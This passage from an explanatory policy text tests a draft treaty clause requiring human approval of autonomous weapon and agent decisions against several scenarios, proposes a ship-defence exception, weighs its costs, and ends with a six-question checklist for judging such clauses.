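Under Draft B, the easy changes mostly achieve what the drafter wants. To use the target program lawfully, the two officers would have to slow it from 600 proposals an hour to 120 at most, and fewer if they take time to consult another source. To use the munition, the crew would have to identify a particular radar before launching it. The planning agent could keep its account if an officer approved each attack. The delegating agent could still pass the approved strike on the depot to other agents, as long as none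 of them added a target.

Draft B fails worst in the ship case. The missiles arrive in 50 seconds and a valid approval takes 60, so the crew couldn't lawfully fire a single interceptor, however many officers were on duty. No navy would accept this clause, and a captain would break the treaty to save the ship.

Reducing the minimum to ten seconds would save the ship but make the 12-second approvals lawful as well. An exception is better because it leaves the condition intact for everything else:

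> 4. A system may fire without approval at a missile, shell or armed drone flying towards the ship, base or vehicle it protects, if a person on site has switched this mode on within the last 30 minutes and can stop it immediately, and the crew have current identification codes and a working link to the wider air picture.

The system can now engage all eight missiles. The other five results don't change. A radar on the ground is not in flight, and the nuclear missiles are aimed at another country, not at the incoming weapons. If paragraph 4 had allowed a system to fire "in defence against a missile attack", a government could have used that wording to justify automatic nuclear retaliation.

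### What the exception costs

The first drawback is that the system could fire by mistake without a person having checked the target. Suppose a navy uses the automatic mode for 100 hours a year and 40 friendly or civilian aircraft pass within range each hour, for a total of 4,000 flights a year. If the system mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile, roughly the rate of the Patriot shootings in 2003, it would fire at an innocent aircraft about once every five years. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because Patriot was a different system used in different conditions, and its crews were involved in the decisions. Pressing the stop button in time would prevent some of these shots.

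The conditions on codes and communications should reduce that risk. They would have ruled out an automatic shot by the battery that destroyed the British Tornado, because its communications equipment hadn't arrived. But an enemy who plans to attack a ship will probably try to jam its links first, which would end the exception just as the missiles appear. The crew would again need an approval that takes 60 seconds, with only 50 seconds of warning. Deleting the communications condition would protect the crew but put nearby friendly pilots at risk. A drafter has to choose between these risks, and a country's navy and air force may disagree about the choice.

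The 30-minute limit is also a nuisance, because a crew under threat for a 12-hour watch would have to renew the mode 24 times. By the tenth renewal, the officer may be pressing the button without looking at the sky. A longer limit would require fewer renewals but leave the mode on after the situation had changed.

The word "vehicle" would also let an invading column of tanks use automatic defences against the defending country's shells. Limiting the exception to a party's own territory would prevent that, but it would also exclude warships on the high seas, which are the reason for the exception.

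Finally, the revised clause is harder to enforce. To judge an unapproved shot, an investigator now needs to know what the target was doing, when someone last switched the mode on, whether the codes were current and whether the link worked. The party that fired holds nearly all of this information, though another country's radar might have recorded the target's flight path.

### A checklist for any clause

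Readers can ask the same six questions about a treaty article, a joint statement or a company's pledge. The last column shows where the drafts, including the revised Draft B, still fall short.

| What to check | Question to ask | Where the drafts fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Decision named | Can a reader list the acts that the clause covers without having to interpret a word like "major"? | A keeps "major". B may miss a cyberattack that shuts down a port. |
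| Threshold stated | Would two engineers who examined the same system separately put it on the same side of the line? | A doesn't define one decision. C has no figures for area or duration. |
| Human act specified | What must the person see and do, for how long, and what happens if nobody answers? | A lets a system go ahead when nobody answers. C requires no approval. |
| Changes during use covered | If someone grants new access or changes a setting at noon, does the clause apply at one minute past? | A and B apply to each use, so they do. C applies too, but lets the change go ahead without a review. |
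| Delegation covered | When one system gets permission from another, can an investigator trace it back to a person who approved that act? | A relies on the scale's reference to a human. C permits any delegation within the set limits. |
| Evidence available | What would show a breach, who holds it, and what follows if it is missing? | None of the drafts requires a record. |

The last row shows a serious gap in Draft B, because an officer could approve a target in two seconds and the government could claim that it took sixty. A fifth paragraph could require a sealed record of every approval and every use of the automatic mode, and treat a missing record as a breach. It would be short and easy to write, but it would let a rival's inspectors ask for details of particular attacks, which many governments would find harder to accept than anything else in the clause.
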